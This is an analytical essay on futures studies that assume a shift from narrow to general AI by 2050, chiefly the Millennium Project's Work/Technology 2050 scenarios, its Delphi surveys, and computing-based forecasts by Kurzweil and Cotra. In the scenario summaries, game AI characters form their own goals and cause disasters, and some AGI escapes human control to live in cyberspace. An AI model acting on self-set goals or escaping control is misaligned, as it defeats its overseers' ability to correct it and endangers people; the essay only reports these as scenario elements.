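# From Narrow to General AI by Mid-Century: What Scenario Studies Assume and What Follows from It

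## What do "narrow" and "general" AI mean in a scenario study?

Some studies of the future of work and government assume that artificial intelligence will have moved from "narrow" systems, each good at one kind of job, to "general" ones by about 2050. The clearest case is Work/Technology 2050, a study by the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, DC that connects futurists around the world. All three of its scenarios share that assumption. How much anyone can conclude from such a study depends on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and people define them differently.

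### Three categories of AI

Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is AI built for one task or a small range of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people at nearly all of that work.

Those are the usual senses, but individual authors add conditions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) instead defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, act autonomously, and meet novel problems with novel strategies about as well as people do, or better. The same document defines ASI as AI that sets its own goals and acts beyond human control and understanding. None of these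 definitions mentions wages, prices or occupations, which makes them awkward to use in scenarios about work.

The vocabulary developed piecemeal. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers, but few people noticed. He meant systems that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Around 2002, the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial, asked friends for alternatives and chose "artificial general intelligence", suggested by his former employee Shane Legg. At the time, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI". Pennachin and Goertzel kept the term "narrow AI" in *Contemporary Approaches to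 Artificial General Intelligence* for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, and placed the vast bulk of the field in this category.

The third category, superintelligence, came from a different source. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book called *Superintelligence* in 2014. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) credits the book with great influence in spreading the idea of machines that outdo people and might take over. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban presented ANI, AGI and ASI together for general readers in *The artificial intelligence revolution*. The Millennium Project uses the same three categories.

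Three labels suggest three separate steps, which made Goertzel himself uneasy. He points out that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though some systems can be more general than others. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, instead describes a spectrum along which a system moves as its tasks become vaguer and richer and its field of action widens.

### Scenarios, forecasts and expert panels

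A scenario describes one possible future in detail without claiming that it is the most likely one. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and can be scored afterwards. "There is a 30% chance that half of all bookkeeping jobs will have gone by 2040" is a forecast. A story about a town in 2040 where those jobs have gone, and about how the council now pays for its schools, is a scenario. If the jobs still exist in 2040, that affects the forecast's score but doesn't show that the scenario was mistaken, since it only described what could happen.

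No tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but Avin argues that scenarios can at least widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing which ones to aim for or avoid.

Every study of this kind has a time horizon, the date up to which it covers the future. (AI testers use the same phrase for the length of task a model can finish.) Most also contain several scenarios that differ on purpose. For example, the government may reform early in one and delay in another. A shared assumption is anything that stays true in all of them. Comparing the scenarios can show the effect of early reform, because reform varies, but it cannot show the effect of AGI if every scenario includes AGI.

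Authors can have a good reason to fix things this way. A future may deserve study because it would be hard to cope with, even if it is not especially probable. But readers easily assume that a future is likely because someone chose to study it.

Many futurists gather material for scenarios with a Delphi, a structured survey of experts that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the late 1950s. Participants are anonymous, which reduces social pressure and keeps forceful personalities from dominating (Steiner 2026, *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*). In the original form, the organisers send out a questionnaire, summarise the answers and send out another, repeating these rounds for months. Gordon and Pease, in *RT Delphi*, introduced a version without rounds.

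Their Real-Time Delphi works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit a panel and put a questionnaire online.
2. A participant gives a rating or an estimate and writes down a reason for it.
3. The software adds the answer to the group's results straight away.
4. The participant comes back as often as she likes, sees her own answers next to the group's current ones, reads the comments, and revises or defends what she said.
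5. At the deadline the organisers close the survey and condense the comments.

In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) found that an early trial of the approach, on energy scenarios for the Millennium Project, produced information about as rich as the slower method's. The Millennium Project also used the roundless approach for its survey on governing AGI, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question.

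The method has weaknesses. One reader of Steiner's article noted that participants see different group results depending on when they log in, so they are not all reacting to the same information. The panel also consists of whoever the organisers managed to recruit, in this case largely through the Millennium Project's own network. Agreement that grows while people can see each other's answers is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered independently. Avin advises reading expert surveys in general as a record of what experts currently believe. They are not calibrated predictions, because all the estimates could be wrong in the same way.

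### Four events that "the transition to AGI" can mean

"The transition to AGI by 2050" can refer to at least four events, which may have different dates: the arrival of the first system that counts as AGI, the point when such a system costs less than human labour, its general use across AI applications, or the automation of every occupation.

Accounting illustrates the differences. The field has used narrow AI for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, by Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chief executive, lists the tax-preparation program TurboTax among existing forms of artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). The dates below are invented to show how far apart the four events could fall.

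| Event | What it would look like in accounting | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | One laboratory has a system that can do all of a senior accountant's mental work, including the odd cases and the awkward questions to the client | 2030 |
| Cheaper than labour | Running the system, and paying someone to catch its mistakes, costs less than the accountant's salary | 2034 |
| General use | Most accounting firms, like most other users of AI, have swapped their single-purpose software for such systems | 2047 |
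| Automation of all occupations | Neither accounting nor any other line of work still needs a paid person | After 2070, or never |

Each gap has different obstacles. Computing and checking costs can keep a working system from being cheap. Widespread adoption then requires firms to move decades of client records out of old software, and tax authorities and insurers to decide who is at fault for errors. Even when nearly every firm uses AGI, the law may require a licensed human to sign audits, and some clients will want a person to complain to. Plumbing and nursing have other obstacles, which progress in accounting would not remove.

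The order isn't fixed either. A system could be cheaper than people on the day it appears, so two of the dates would coincide. Or a narrow tax program could stay so cheap that firms keep using it, which would delay the general use of AGI even if AGI worked well.

Under the invented dates, "AGI by 2050" could appear in every scenario and be correct even if many accountants were still working in 2050. The Millennium Project's definition of AGI alone determines only when AGI arrives. The questions in expert surveys cover several of these events in different words, which is one reason the surveys' dates are hard to compare.

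### Are today's models narrow or general?

The categories "narrow" and "general" were easy to apply when AI meant chess programs and face recognition. Glenn's paper, which discusses the original ChatGPT, already adds a "gray area" between them. His examples include Gato, a single DeepMind network that performed 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Most well-known AI systems of 2026 would also belong in that gray area.

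*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that many capabilities are improving together but that reliability in complex real-world tasks is still insufficient. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits both parts of this description. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments in which a system has to work out the goal without instructions in words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

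Capable AI systems can still be unreliable. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, Astra could handle 12 hours of independent work at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. Even one failure in five would be too many for an accountant. The same article reports that an AI running a small San Francisco shop by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Physical work is further behind. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

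Researchers call this profile "jagged". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that abilities vary so much between tasks that no single measure captures them easily. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a practical problem with this unevenness. A system can do well on one task and fail on a similar one, and a small change of wording can make the difference. A high average score is therefore of little use to someone who can't tell where the system will fail. Breadth and dependability are separate qualities, but the line from ANI to AGI can represent only one of them, so some researchers grade both. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites a scale of depth and breadth on which the leading language models of 2024 ranked as "Emerging AGI" and had not yet reached the "Competent" level.

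The Millennium Project still separates narrow AI (ANI) from general AI (AGI). Its 2023 survey asked how effective a UN agency would be if it had one division for ANI, "including frontier models" (the most capable models of the day), and another just for AGI. The question appears again in the organisation's book, Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Of 190 respondents, 41% rated the idea high or very high, 33% chose "50/50" and 26% rated it low or very low. These figures don't show whether the panel thought frontier models were narrow, because the organisers had already classed them as ANI in the question. In several comments, respondents criticised the distinction itself. One expected that telling ANI from AGI in real life would be very complicated, while another saw a clear distinction, like the one between tools and people.

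Glenn's own argument for calling current systems less than general runs along the same lines. ANI is a tool, according to Glenn (2025), in *Future of AGI*, a set of slides from June of that year, while AGI would be an actor that uses tools and improves its intelligence without human help. He grants that general-purpose AI handles more tasks than ANI does, but it is "not yet AGI". So a longer list of tasks would not settle the matter for him. What counts is initiative and self-improvement. (The slides also sit badly with the survey question, since they place general-purpose AI above ANI and the question placed it inside.)

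Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every task, because everyone makes mistakes and no one can do everything. They also argue that since people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, it is fair to judge machines the same way. Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their tiers of evidence as ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. The comment argues that language models had already met the first two tiers and that few humans ever meet the third.

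They agree with Glenn that models do not form goals of their own, but deny that this matters, because an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. So this dispute is much more about the definition than about the machines.

Philosophers discussing the comment in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found that reply too hasty. Will Conner thought it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all, because a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent.

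In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the more practical objection that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which high scores on well-known tests do not establish. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, which the party making the claim usually chooses. Both points weaken much of the evidence from early 2026. They apply less to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, because the environments were unfamiliar and an outside body, ARC Prize, ran the test. However, a change of set-up still moved that score by 37 points.

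An accountant planning a career would do better to ask when AI will come into general use than when AGI will arrive, and can leave much of the question of definition unsettled. Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition. If they are right, AGI had arrived by February 2026, while accountants were still employed, and a scenario that predicts AGI by 2050 predicts something that has already happened. If Glenn is right, AGI will arrive only when a machine acts on its own initiative and improves itself, and such a machine might still be too expensive or too erratic to do accounting.

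## What does the Work/Technology 2050 study assume about general AI?

Work/Technology 2050 assumes that AGI appears in the 2030s in all three of its scenarios, and that most uses of AI will have moved to it by 2050. The Millennium Project started the study in 2015 to work out what governments, employers, schools and others could do if new technology put very large numbers of people out of work, and published the final report in September 2019. The study's published survey questions cover unemployment, incomes and policy, but not whether or when AGI will arrive.

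### How the study worked

According to the pre-publication draft of The Millennium Project's final report, *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), the staff first reviewed existing research for questions that earlier studies had missed or answered badly. They then put these questions to a Real-Time Delphi panel of about 300 people from some 45 countries. The Millennium Project's local groups, called Nodes, picked the participants. In *2050*, an analysis of this first survey for a German audience, Daheim and Wintermann give the exact number as 298, of whom 37% came from Europe and 33% from the United States and Canada. Men outnumbered women four to one.

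The staff used the answers to write three scenarios of about ten pages each. More than 450 people commented on the drafts through three further questionnaires, and by June 2016 the Millennium Project was working on the final versions. National workshops then looked for ways to deal with the problems in the scenarios, generally splitting into five groups (education, government, business and labour, science and technology, and culture). Participants made more than 250 suggestions, such as teaching about the future in schools alongside history, or setting up a national agency to assess new technology. The staff condensed these into 93 actions. Five new Delphi panels, one for each field, rated how effective and feasible each action would be, and the staff combined everything in the final report.

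Kuusi and Heinonen (2020), in *Tulevaisuuspolkuja kapeasta tekoälystä vahvaan tekoälyyn* ("Future paths from narrow AI to strong AI"), call the Work/Technology 2050 study the largest project in the Millennium Project's history by duration, number of participants and geographical spread.

The published counts disagree, mostly in small ways. The "over 300" people in the first survey are evidently the 298, rounded up. The Millennium Project gives 94 actions in some places and 93 in others, but the five panels' lists contain 20, 22, 19, 17 and 15 actions, which makes 93. For the workshops it gives 17, 18 and 20 countries. The 17 comes from an earlier stage, when there had been only 24 workshops. The list of the eventual 30 or so names 19 countries and one European network of foresight specialists, so "20 countries" probably counts the network as a country. (A library's summary of the published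 version, The Millennium Project's *Work/technology* (2019), has 29 countries, which looks like a slip.)

The Millennium Project uses the figure of 450 for the people who reviewed the draft scenarios, for everyone who took part in the first four surveys, and for everyone who took part in all nine. It is unlikely to be right for all three. Regional charts for four of the five rating panels show between 117 and 165 places each, or 580 in total. Either many people sat on more than one panel or the number of participants was well above 450.

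These discrepancies matter little, since nobody calculates anything from the totals. Who the participants were matters more. Kuusi and Heinonen describe the people who rated the actions as mainly futures researchers, broad and open-minded in their thinking. They are a reasonable group to ask for policy ideas but a less obvious one to rely on for the date of a technical breakthrough, and people who study radical change for a living may be more inclined than most to expect it.

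### Three stories with AGI in the 2030s

The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) contains the full text of the stories. In each, a narrator looks back from 2050.

Scenario 1, "It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag", is the business-as-usual story. The United States, the European Union and China run large brain-research projects, and these combine with progress in narrow AI to produce AGI in the 2030s. As in the Millennium Project's later definition, this AGI adapts to many purposes and rewrites its own code. By the mid-2030s it can learn almost anything much faster than people can, so retraining programmes fall behind.

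The feared mass unemployment still doesn't happen. Trade unions and some entrepreneurs push for machines that help workers instead of replacing them, new industries develop around synthetic biology (the design of new organisms), and some countries introduce a basic income. A few authoritarian governments try to keep AGI out, mostly without success. About a billion people in poorer regions still live from informal work that the new technology has hardly changed. Around 2040, some computer-game characters with advanced AI develop goals of their own and cause a few disasters, which volunteer hackers eventually bring under control. Many people in 2050 fear superintelligence and try to prepare for it.

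In "Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair" (scenario 2), politicians are too busy with short-term quarrels to notice how fast AI and robotics will wipe out one business after another, starting in the late 2020s and early 2030s. The scenario dates AGI only late in the text and almost in passing, when narrow AI starts to create more narrow AI and "in parallel AGI was developed in the 2030s". Software experts warn that AI needs off-switches, but so many developers work so fast that few safeguards exist. Organised crime grows rich and powerful by using programs to steal money and fix elections. By 2050, some AGI has escaped human control and lives in cyberspace like a new species, and machines design better machines without human involvement. People see unexplained events as early signs of superintelligence, and a new religion has grown up around these events.

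"If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy" (scenario 3) is close to a utopia. In the mid-2020s the public starts to believe that AGI is coming and worries that superintelligence will follow before anyone is ready. A movement to stop all AGI research fails, but the pressure makes developers cooperate on safety. AGI emerges in the mid-2030s and starts coordinating the many narrow programs that run waste collection, flood control and driverless vehicles. This makes cities cheaper to run and helps governments afford a basic income. By 2050 narrow systems have "slowly but surely" given way to a shared AGI that nobody owns, and people also depend on a friendly superintelligence that they don't fully understand.

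| Scenario | When AGI appears | AGI in 2050 | Superintelligence in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A Mixed Bag | 2030s; learns much faster than people by the mid-2030s | In wide but uneven use | Feared, after a few early incidents |
| 2. Turmoil | 2030s | Partly out of control; the text is vague about how widely people use it | Apparently beginning |
| 3. If Humans Were Free | Mid-2030s | Has largely taken over from narrow AI | Present and friendly |

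AGI arrives at practically the same time in all three scenarios, which differ mainly in how well people prepare. The short summaries that open The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), the draft for the workshops, describe this difference. In Turmoil, governments fail to anticipate the impacts of AGI and have no strategy when unemployment explodes in the 2030s. In If Humans Were Free, governments anticipate these impacts, research how to phase in a basic income, and promote self-employment.

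That comparison suits a study about policy, but it can't show how much to spend on preparing for something that may not happen by 2050.

### From the arrival of AGI to its general use

According to Kuusi and Heinonen, all three scenarios assume that by about 2050 at the latest, AI applications have generally moved from narrow AI to AGI. This is a stronger assumption than that AGI exists by then. They place the critical moment for work, and for humanity in general, at the point when AGI has matured into the typical form of AI. They associate AGI with the ability to act independently and flexibly in many kinds of situation, and to think and communicate in human language or something like it. Their examples of progress on language, in 2020, were Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Kuusi and Heinonen (2022) later reviewed the study for an academic journal in English, in an article named after the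 same shift, *Scenarios From Artificial Narrow Intelligence to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The scenarios support this to different degrees. *If Humans Were Free* fits it almost word for word, because AGI replaces narrow systems in that scenario. In *Turmoil*, AGI is powerful and dangerous, but the narrator never says what share of ordinary AI applications it runs, so a bank or a bus company there could still be using narrow software.

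A Mixed Bag is the most interesting case because its wording changed. In the 2016 draft the narrator, speaking in 2050, reports that most people expect nearly everyone to have access to the full range of new technologies "when artificial general intelligence (AGI) passes human intelligence by most definitions", so that moment still lay in the future. By 2018 the sentence instead linked this expected access to AGI being "fully integrated in all sectors of society". The older wording fits poorly with other passages in the same draft, in which people can no longer learn as fast as machines connected to AGI. Still, the draft left some room for the transition to be incomplete in 2050, and the revision removed most of it. Kuusi and Heinonen summarize the scenario as one in which human-level AGI is in wide use by about 2050, except in some countries that have fallen behind.

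They also place the scenarios in a table with two dimensions, the speed at which AGI develops and the way basic income comes in. In English it looks like this:

| | Slower development of AGI | Fast development of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic income introduced widely** | | Scenario 3: If Humans Were Free |
| **Basic income introduced gradually** | Scenario 1: A Mixed Bag | |
| **Basic income introduced too slowly** | | Scenario 2: Turmoil |

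Work/Technology 2050 uses "basic income" to mean a secure living that doesn't depend on what a person can earn in the open labour market. A government could require people to study or do public work in return.

### What the table leaves out

Kuusi and Heinonen warn that their account simplifies the scenarios considerably and contains much of their own interpretation. The label "slower" is an example. Going by the dates, AGI is no slower in A Mixed Bag than in Turmoil, since it arrives in the 2030s in both. The narrator of A Mixed Bag recalls that the speed of narrow AI's development and the beginnings of AGI "surprised many" and set off protests around the world.

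The slowdown in that scenario is mainly in the uptake of the technology. Some regions take a long time to automate, and machines replace workers more slowly than optimists had expected. Kuusi and Heinonen partly acknowledge this when they write that progress in developing AI, "and especially" in putting it to use, is slow compared with what is technically possible. They add an example that they admit is not in the report, in which the European Union bans many applications of AI out of ethical concern, much as it restricted genetically modified plants. Such a ban would also delay the use of AGI, but it would not stop a laboratory in California or Shenzhen from building it. A heading such as "slower spread of AGI" would therefore describe the scenario better.

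Even if one accepts the labels, three of the six cells are empty, and no row of the table contains two scenarios with the same policy on basic income but different speeds of AGI. A reader therefore can't isolate the effect of speed. For example, A Mixed Bag and If Humans Were Free differ in both speed and policy, so comparing them doesn't reveal which one produced the difference in outcomes.

Turmoil and If Humans Were Free do share a column, so that comparison is cleaner, but they differ in much more than basic income. In Turmoil, public debate has collapsed, crime syndicates buy government decisions and countries no longer cooperate. In If Humans Were Free, the United States and China agree on a joint climate goal and a new international prosecution system is shrinking organised crime. These differences might still make Turmoil go badly and If Humans Were Free go well if their basic income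 policies were swapped.

Kuusi and Heinonen comment on one of the empty cells, in which AGI advances quickly in the world of A Mixed Bag through breakthroughs that take societies by surprise. They think this would considerably raise the risk of a bad outcome. I'd have expected this to be the most useful story for a government, because it combines half-finished reforms with a technology that is ahead of schedule.

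 Nobody wrote it, though, so the cell holds only their judgement.

The study also has no scenario in which AI has become very good at many separate tasks by 2050 but AGI still hasn't arrived. Such a scenario would have been informative because much of the damage in Turmoil begins before AGI arrives. Businesses start to fail in the late 2020s, when AI is still narrow. Without a scenario in which AI stays narrow, a reader can't judge how much of the later collapse, if any, requires AGI.

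The study has no scenario without AGI. The closest it comes is a movement in If Humans Were Free that tries to stop AGI research, and the narrator dismisses that movement in half a sentence. Kuusi and Heinonen's 2020 article criticises the scenarios for neglecting climate change and population growth in Africa, the Middle East and Western Asia, but it doesn't mention this gap.

The scenarios also include no early case, although AGI is already here if Chen and colleagues are right. They cover only one decade of possible arrival dates.

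### What the panellists believed about timing

Daheim and Wintermann list eight key questions from the first survey, on topics such as unemployment, the cost of living, the income gap and guaranteed income. None is about when AGI might arrive. The first is what share of the world could be unemployed in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050 if social and economic systems stay the same and technology keeps accelerating. A respondent could give a high figure for 2050 because she expected AGI, or because she thought narrow AI and robots would be enough to cause high unemployment.

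Panellists wrote more than 1,000 comments, and Daheim and Wintermann report that the pace of change was among the most hotly debated subjects. Many saw no slowdown coming in automation and AI. Others thought the pace was being exaggerated and expected "true (self-learning)" AI only at the end of the study period or later. One panellist did not expect self-learning AI by 2050, but said it would change everything if it came. Most respondents expected a transformation of work over the next ten to twenty years, but they were describing the gradual automation of more and more professions, which doesn't require AGI.

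This evidence is limited because Daheim and Wintermann don't give the number of sceptics, and "self-learning AI" is not quite AGI, although they describe it as something that would upset many knowledge-based professions. But it does show that the organisers had seen a later date when they designed the scenarios. The last of the eight questions also asked panellists which themes and dimensions the scenarios should use. The staff could have written one scenario to reflect the sceptics' view, but they put AGI in the 2030s in all three.

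The rest of the study treated general AI as less certain than the scenarios did. One suggested action for governments was to use narrow AI in public decisions, "but if general AI is invented, then that too". In the conclusions of the 2019 draft, The Millennium Project listed AGI among the "more distant possibilities", after the first effects of narrow AI, robotics and drones. Members of the science and technology panel disagreed. One feared that superintelligence might follow AGI at an unknown speed, so that waiting too long to regulate would be fatal. Another considered the Internet of Things, the networking of everyday devices, "far more inevitable than human-level AI". A third saw some value in drawing up alternative roadmaps to AGI but thought that "to give a timeframe is pure guessing".

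Kuusi and Heinonen infer that probably only a few panellists doubted that human-level AI would be spreading by 2050, although they cite no question about timing. Their discussion focuses on three actions that they connect with the shift to AGI, each with an average effectiveness rating of about 7 out of 10. They suggest that the panellists who gave the lowest ratings probably expected the shift later than the others.

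A rating of an action's effectiveness is weak evidence of what a panellist believes about AGI. A panellist might give international AI standards a low score because she distrusts governments or thinks rules would hold back a young technology, and the report includes comments of both kinds. Another might doubt that AGI will come by 2050 and still give the standards a high score as a precaution. Two of the three actions don't mention AGI in the original English. One calls for films, games and music with more positive stories about technologically augmented humans, and the other calls for research on how to prevent conflict between augmented and ordinary people, so someone could have strong views on both without having any opinion about AGI.

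Kuusi and Heinonen may still be right about the panel, since futurists who volunteer for a study of technology in 2050 probably lean towards expecting AGI by then. But the organisers collected estimates of unemployment for four separate years, and could have used the same questionnaire to ask when panellists expected AGI.

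## What reasons are given for expecting general AI by the 2050s?

Work/Technology 2050 has no dates from its panel, so it needs other grounds for expecting AGI by the 2050s. The study and its Finnish reviewers, Kuusi and Heinonen, offer several reasons for looking at 2050, but most concern what happens after a technology arrives. Forecasts based on computing power come closer to an argument about when AGI will arrive.

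### Why the study looks as far ahead as 2050

The Millennium Project gives two reasons for choosing 2050. The date is far enough away to consider a technology's second and third consequences as well as its first, and it leaves time for cultural changes that could ease the transition. For example, driverless lorries would first put drivers out of work. Roadside cafés would close later, and later still people in nearby towns might stop thinking that someone needs a job to be respectable. A study ending in 2030 might cover only the lost driving jobs.

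That is a good reason to study 2050 whether or not AGI arrives, because narrow AI can drive a lorry.

Kuusi and Heinonen say 2050 suits the study because interactions between technologies will probably need about 30 years to take full effect. The 2019 draft's explanation for the choice of year does not include this figure. The narrator of A Mixed Bag makes a similar point about the internet. He dates its protocol to the late 1960s and says that the world noticed it only in the 1990s and that it then took another 30 years to reach half the world.

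This reasoning works against the study's own assumption about AGI, because the 30 years can only start once the technology exists. Counting from 2020 makes sense for robots and narrow AI, but AGI appears in the 2030s in all three scenarios, so the same rule would put its full effects in the 2060s. AGI might well spread faster than the internet did, because the cables, phones and data centres are already there, but that would be a reason not to apply the 30-year rule to AGI.

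Kuusi and Heinonen also appeal to what they call a basic result of innovation research, often known as Amara's law, that people overestimate the early effects of a breakthrough and underestimate the later ones. In one of their examples, forecasters in the early 1980s expected paper to vanish quickly from offices. It began to disappear only after 2000, and the change then surprised many paper companies. Their other example is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM moved it into health care, where it progressed much more slowly than the company had suggested in 2015. Its treatment recommendations were not much better than an average doctor's, and a few were bizarre. By 2020 doctors in Europe and the United States hardly used it.

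Watson is a weaker example than paper because it went through only the disappointing half of the pattern, while paper went through both. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022, and computers became good at medical questions through language models, a different technology. The pattern also favours inventions that eventually succeeded, because nobody tracks the long-term effects of the ones that failed. It is a decent reason not to dismiss AGI over Watson's disappointing results, but it would fit AGI arriving in 2035, 2050 or 2090 equally well.

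The Millennium Project opens its draft with warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates that AI might grow beyond human control. Kuusi and Heinonen recall that futurists began paying attention to deep learning at about the same time, around the start of 2015. These warnings were less independent than they look, since Musk and Gates had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They were also more about danger than dates. The Millennium Project itself relies little on them. In the next sentence it sets aside the question of whether AI will turn into a science-fiction nightmare, and argues that new technology could cause mass unemployment either way. Such warnings are a fair reason to study AGI, but surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of when it might arrive.

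### Brain research and the race between companies

The scenarios explain how AGI comes about. If Humans Were Free describes an "AI Race" among Google, IBM, Facebook, Baidu, SAP and universities such as MIT, alongside the brain projects of the United States, the European Union and China. In this scenario, neurobiologists and engineers work out how the brain functions and use what they learn to build better AI.

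Expecting brain research to lead to general AI was reasonable when the Millennium Project drafted the scenarios in 2016. The brain was the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and governments had just started to spend heavily on understanding it. The EU's Human Brain Project began in 2013 and aimed to simulate a human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, a shared research platform called EBRAINS and computers with chips modelled on neurons, but not a simulated human brain. The American BRAIN Initiative, also announced in 2013, has paid mainly for tools to record and map brain cells, and its researchers have catalogued the cell types of the whole mouse brain. China's brain project formally started only in 2021. This work is useful to neuroscience and medicine, but none of it led to the systems that people now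 argue about calling AGI.

Those systems grew out of language models. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Developers train a network on a large, generic collection of internet text until it can write sensible English on many subjects. They then train it further on examples of a particular job, such as transcripts of customer service calls, and use people's ratings to improve it. No step requires a theory of how the brain works. The basic design of artificial neural networks does come from a simplified model of nerve cells, but researchers adopted that model in the 1940s, long before these projects.

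The race between companies has proved a much better explanation, since companies did compete and spent enormous sums doing so. But the scenario's list of companies includes SAP and omits OpenAI, which was then a few months old and later released ChatGPT.

If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the scenarios will have been right about the decade but wrong about much of the explanation, and the correct date won't show that their reasoning was reliable. The Human Brain Project's failure to simulate a brain didn't make AGI any less likely, since another route had opened. Anyone who finds the 2030s plausible today must rely on the progress of language models, which the scenarios don't mention.

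### Kurzweil and the price of computing

The idea of a turning point around 2050 predates the study. Kuusi and Heinonen recall a 2004 seminar of the Finnish Society for Futures Studies, where transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) announced that AI would merge the new technologies into a "singularity" by about 2050 at the latest. The transhumanists said the world would change radically after that. Kuusi and Heinonen name Ray Kurzweil as the leading writer on the subject.

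Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is based on how much computation $1,000 can buy. He plotted this from the mechanical calculators of around 1900 to modern chips, found exponential growth across several changes of technology, and extended the curve. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and used the curve to predict when $1,000 would buy that much computing power. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and placed the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

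Kurzweil's mid-century date is for the singularity. He expected AGI 16 years earlier, so citing him for "AGI by 2050" attributes to him a much weaker claim than he made.

Kurzweil's argument is a reason to expect AGI because it contains a mechanism and a date that people can check. Its weak step is from hardware to intelligence. Fast chips still need software, and Kurzweil expected much of that to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, the same route as the brain projects. Cheap computing did turn out to be crucial, but mainly because it allowed companies to train very large networks.

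### Cotra's estimate from training compute

Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to *train* a powerful system, and when somebody could afford it. Her target was "transformative AI" (the TAI of her title), a model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running. This differs slightly from AGI, which the Millennium Project defines without mentioning effects on the world, but many people use the forecast dates for the two interchangeably.

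Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide from a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the method. In outline, it works like this:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how fast computation will get cheaper, and how much a developer will spend on one training run.
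4. For each year, calculate the probability that a developer can afford the amount required.

The first step was the hardest because nobody had ever trained such a system. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called "biological anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Basis for the guess | Median FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
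| Network with a brain's processing power, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network with a brain's processing power, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network with a brain's processing power, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

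For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The three rows for networks with a brain's processing power carry 65% of the weight, and Cotra calculated them with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. KP^α is the number of such trials that training takes. It grows with P, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

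Cotra's central value for F was 10¹⁶, about ten times her estimate for the brain, and for P it was 3 × 10¹⁴. If the horizon is 30 seconds and training takes one trial per parameter, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, which matches the table's figure for short tasks. If each trial lasted a year, the total would be about 10³⁸ FLOP.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that handles customer calls gets useful feedback within minutes. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole human generations, and training those abilities could require trials that last years.

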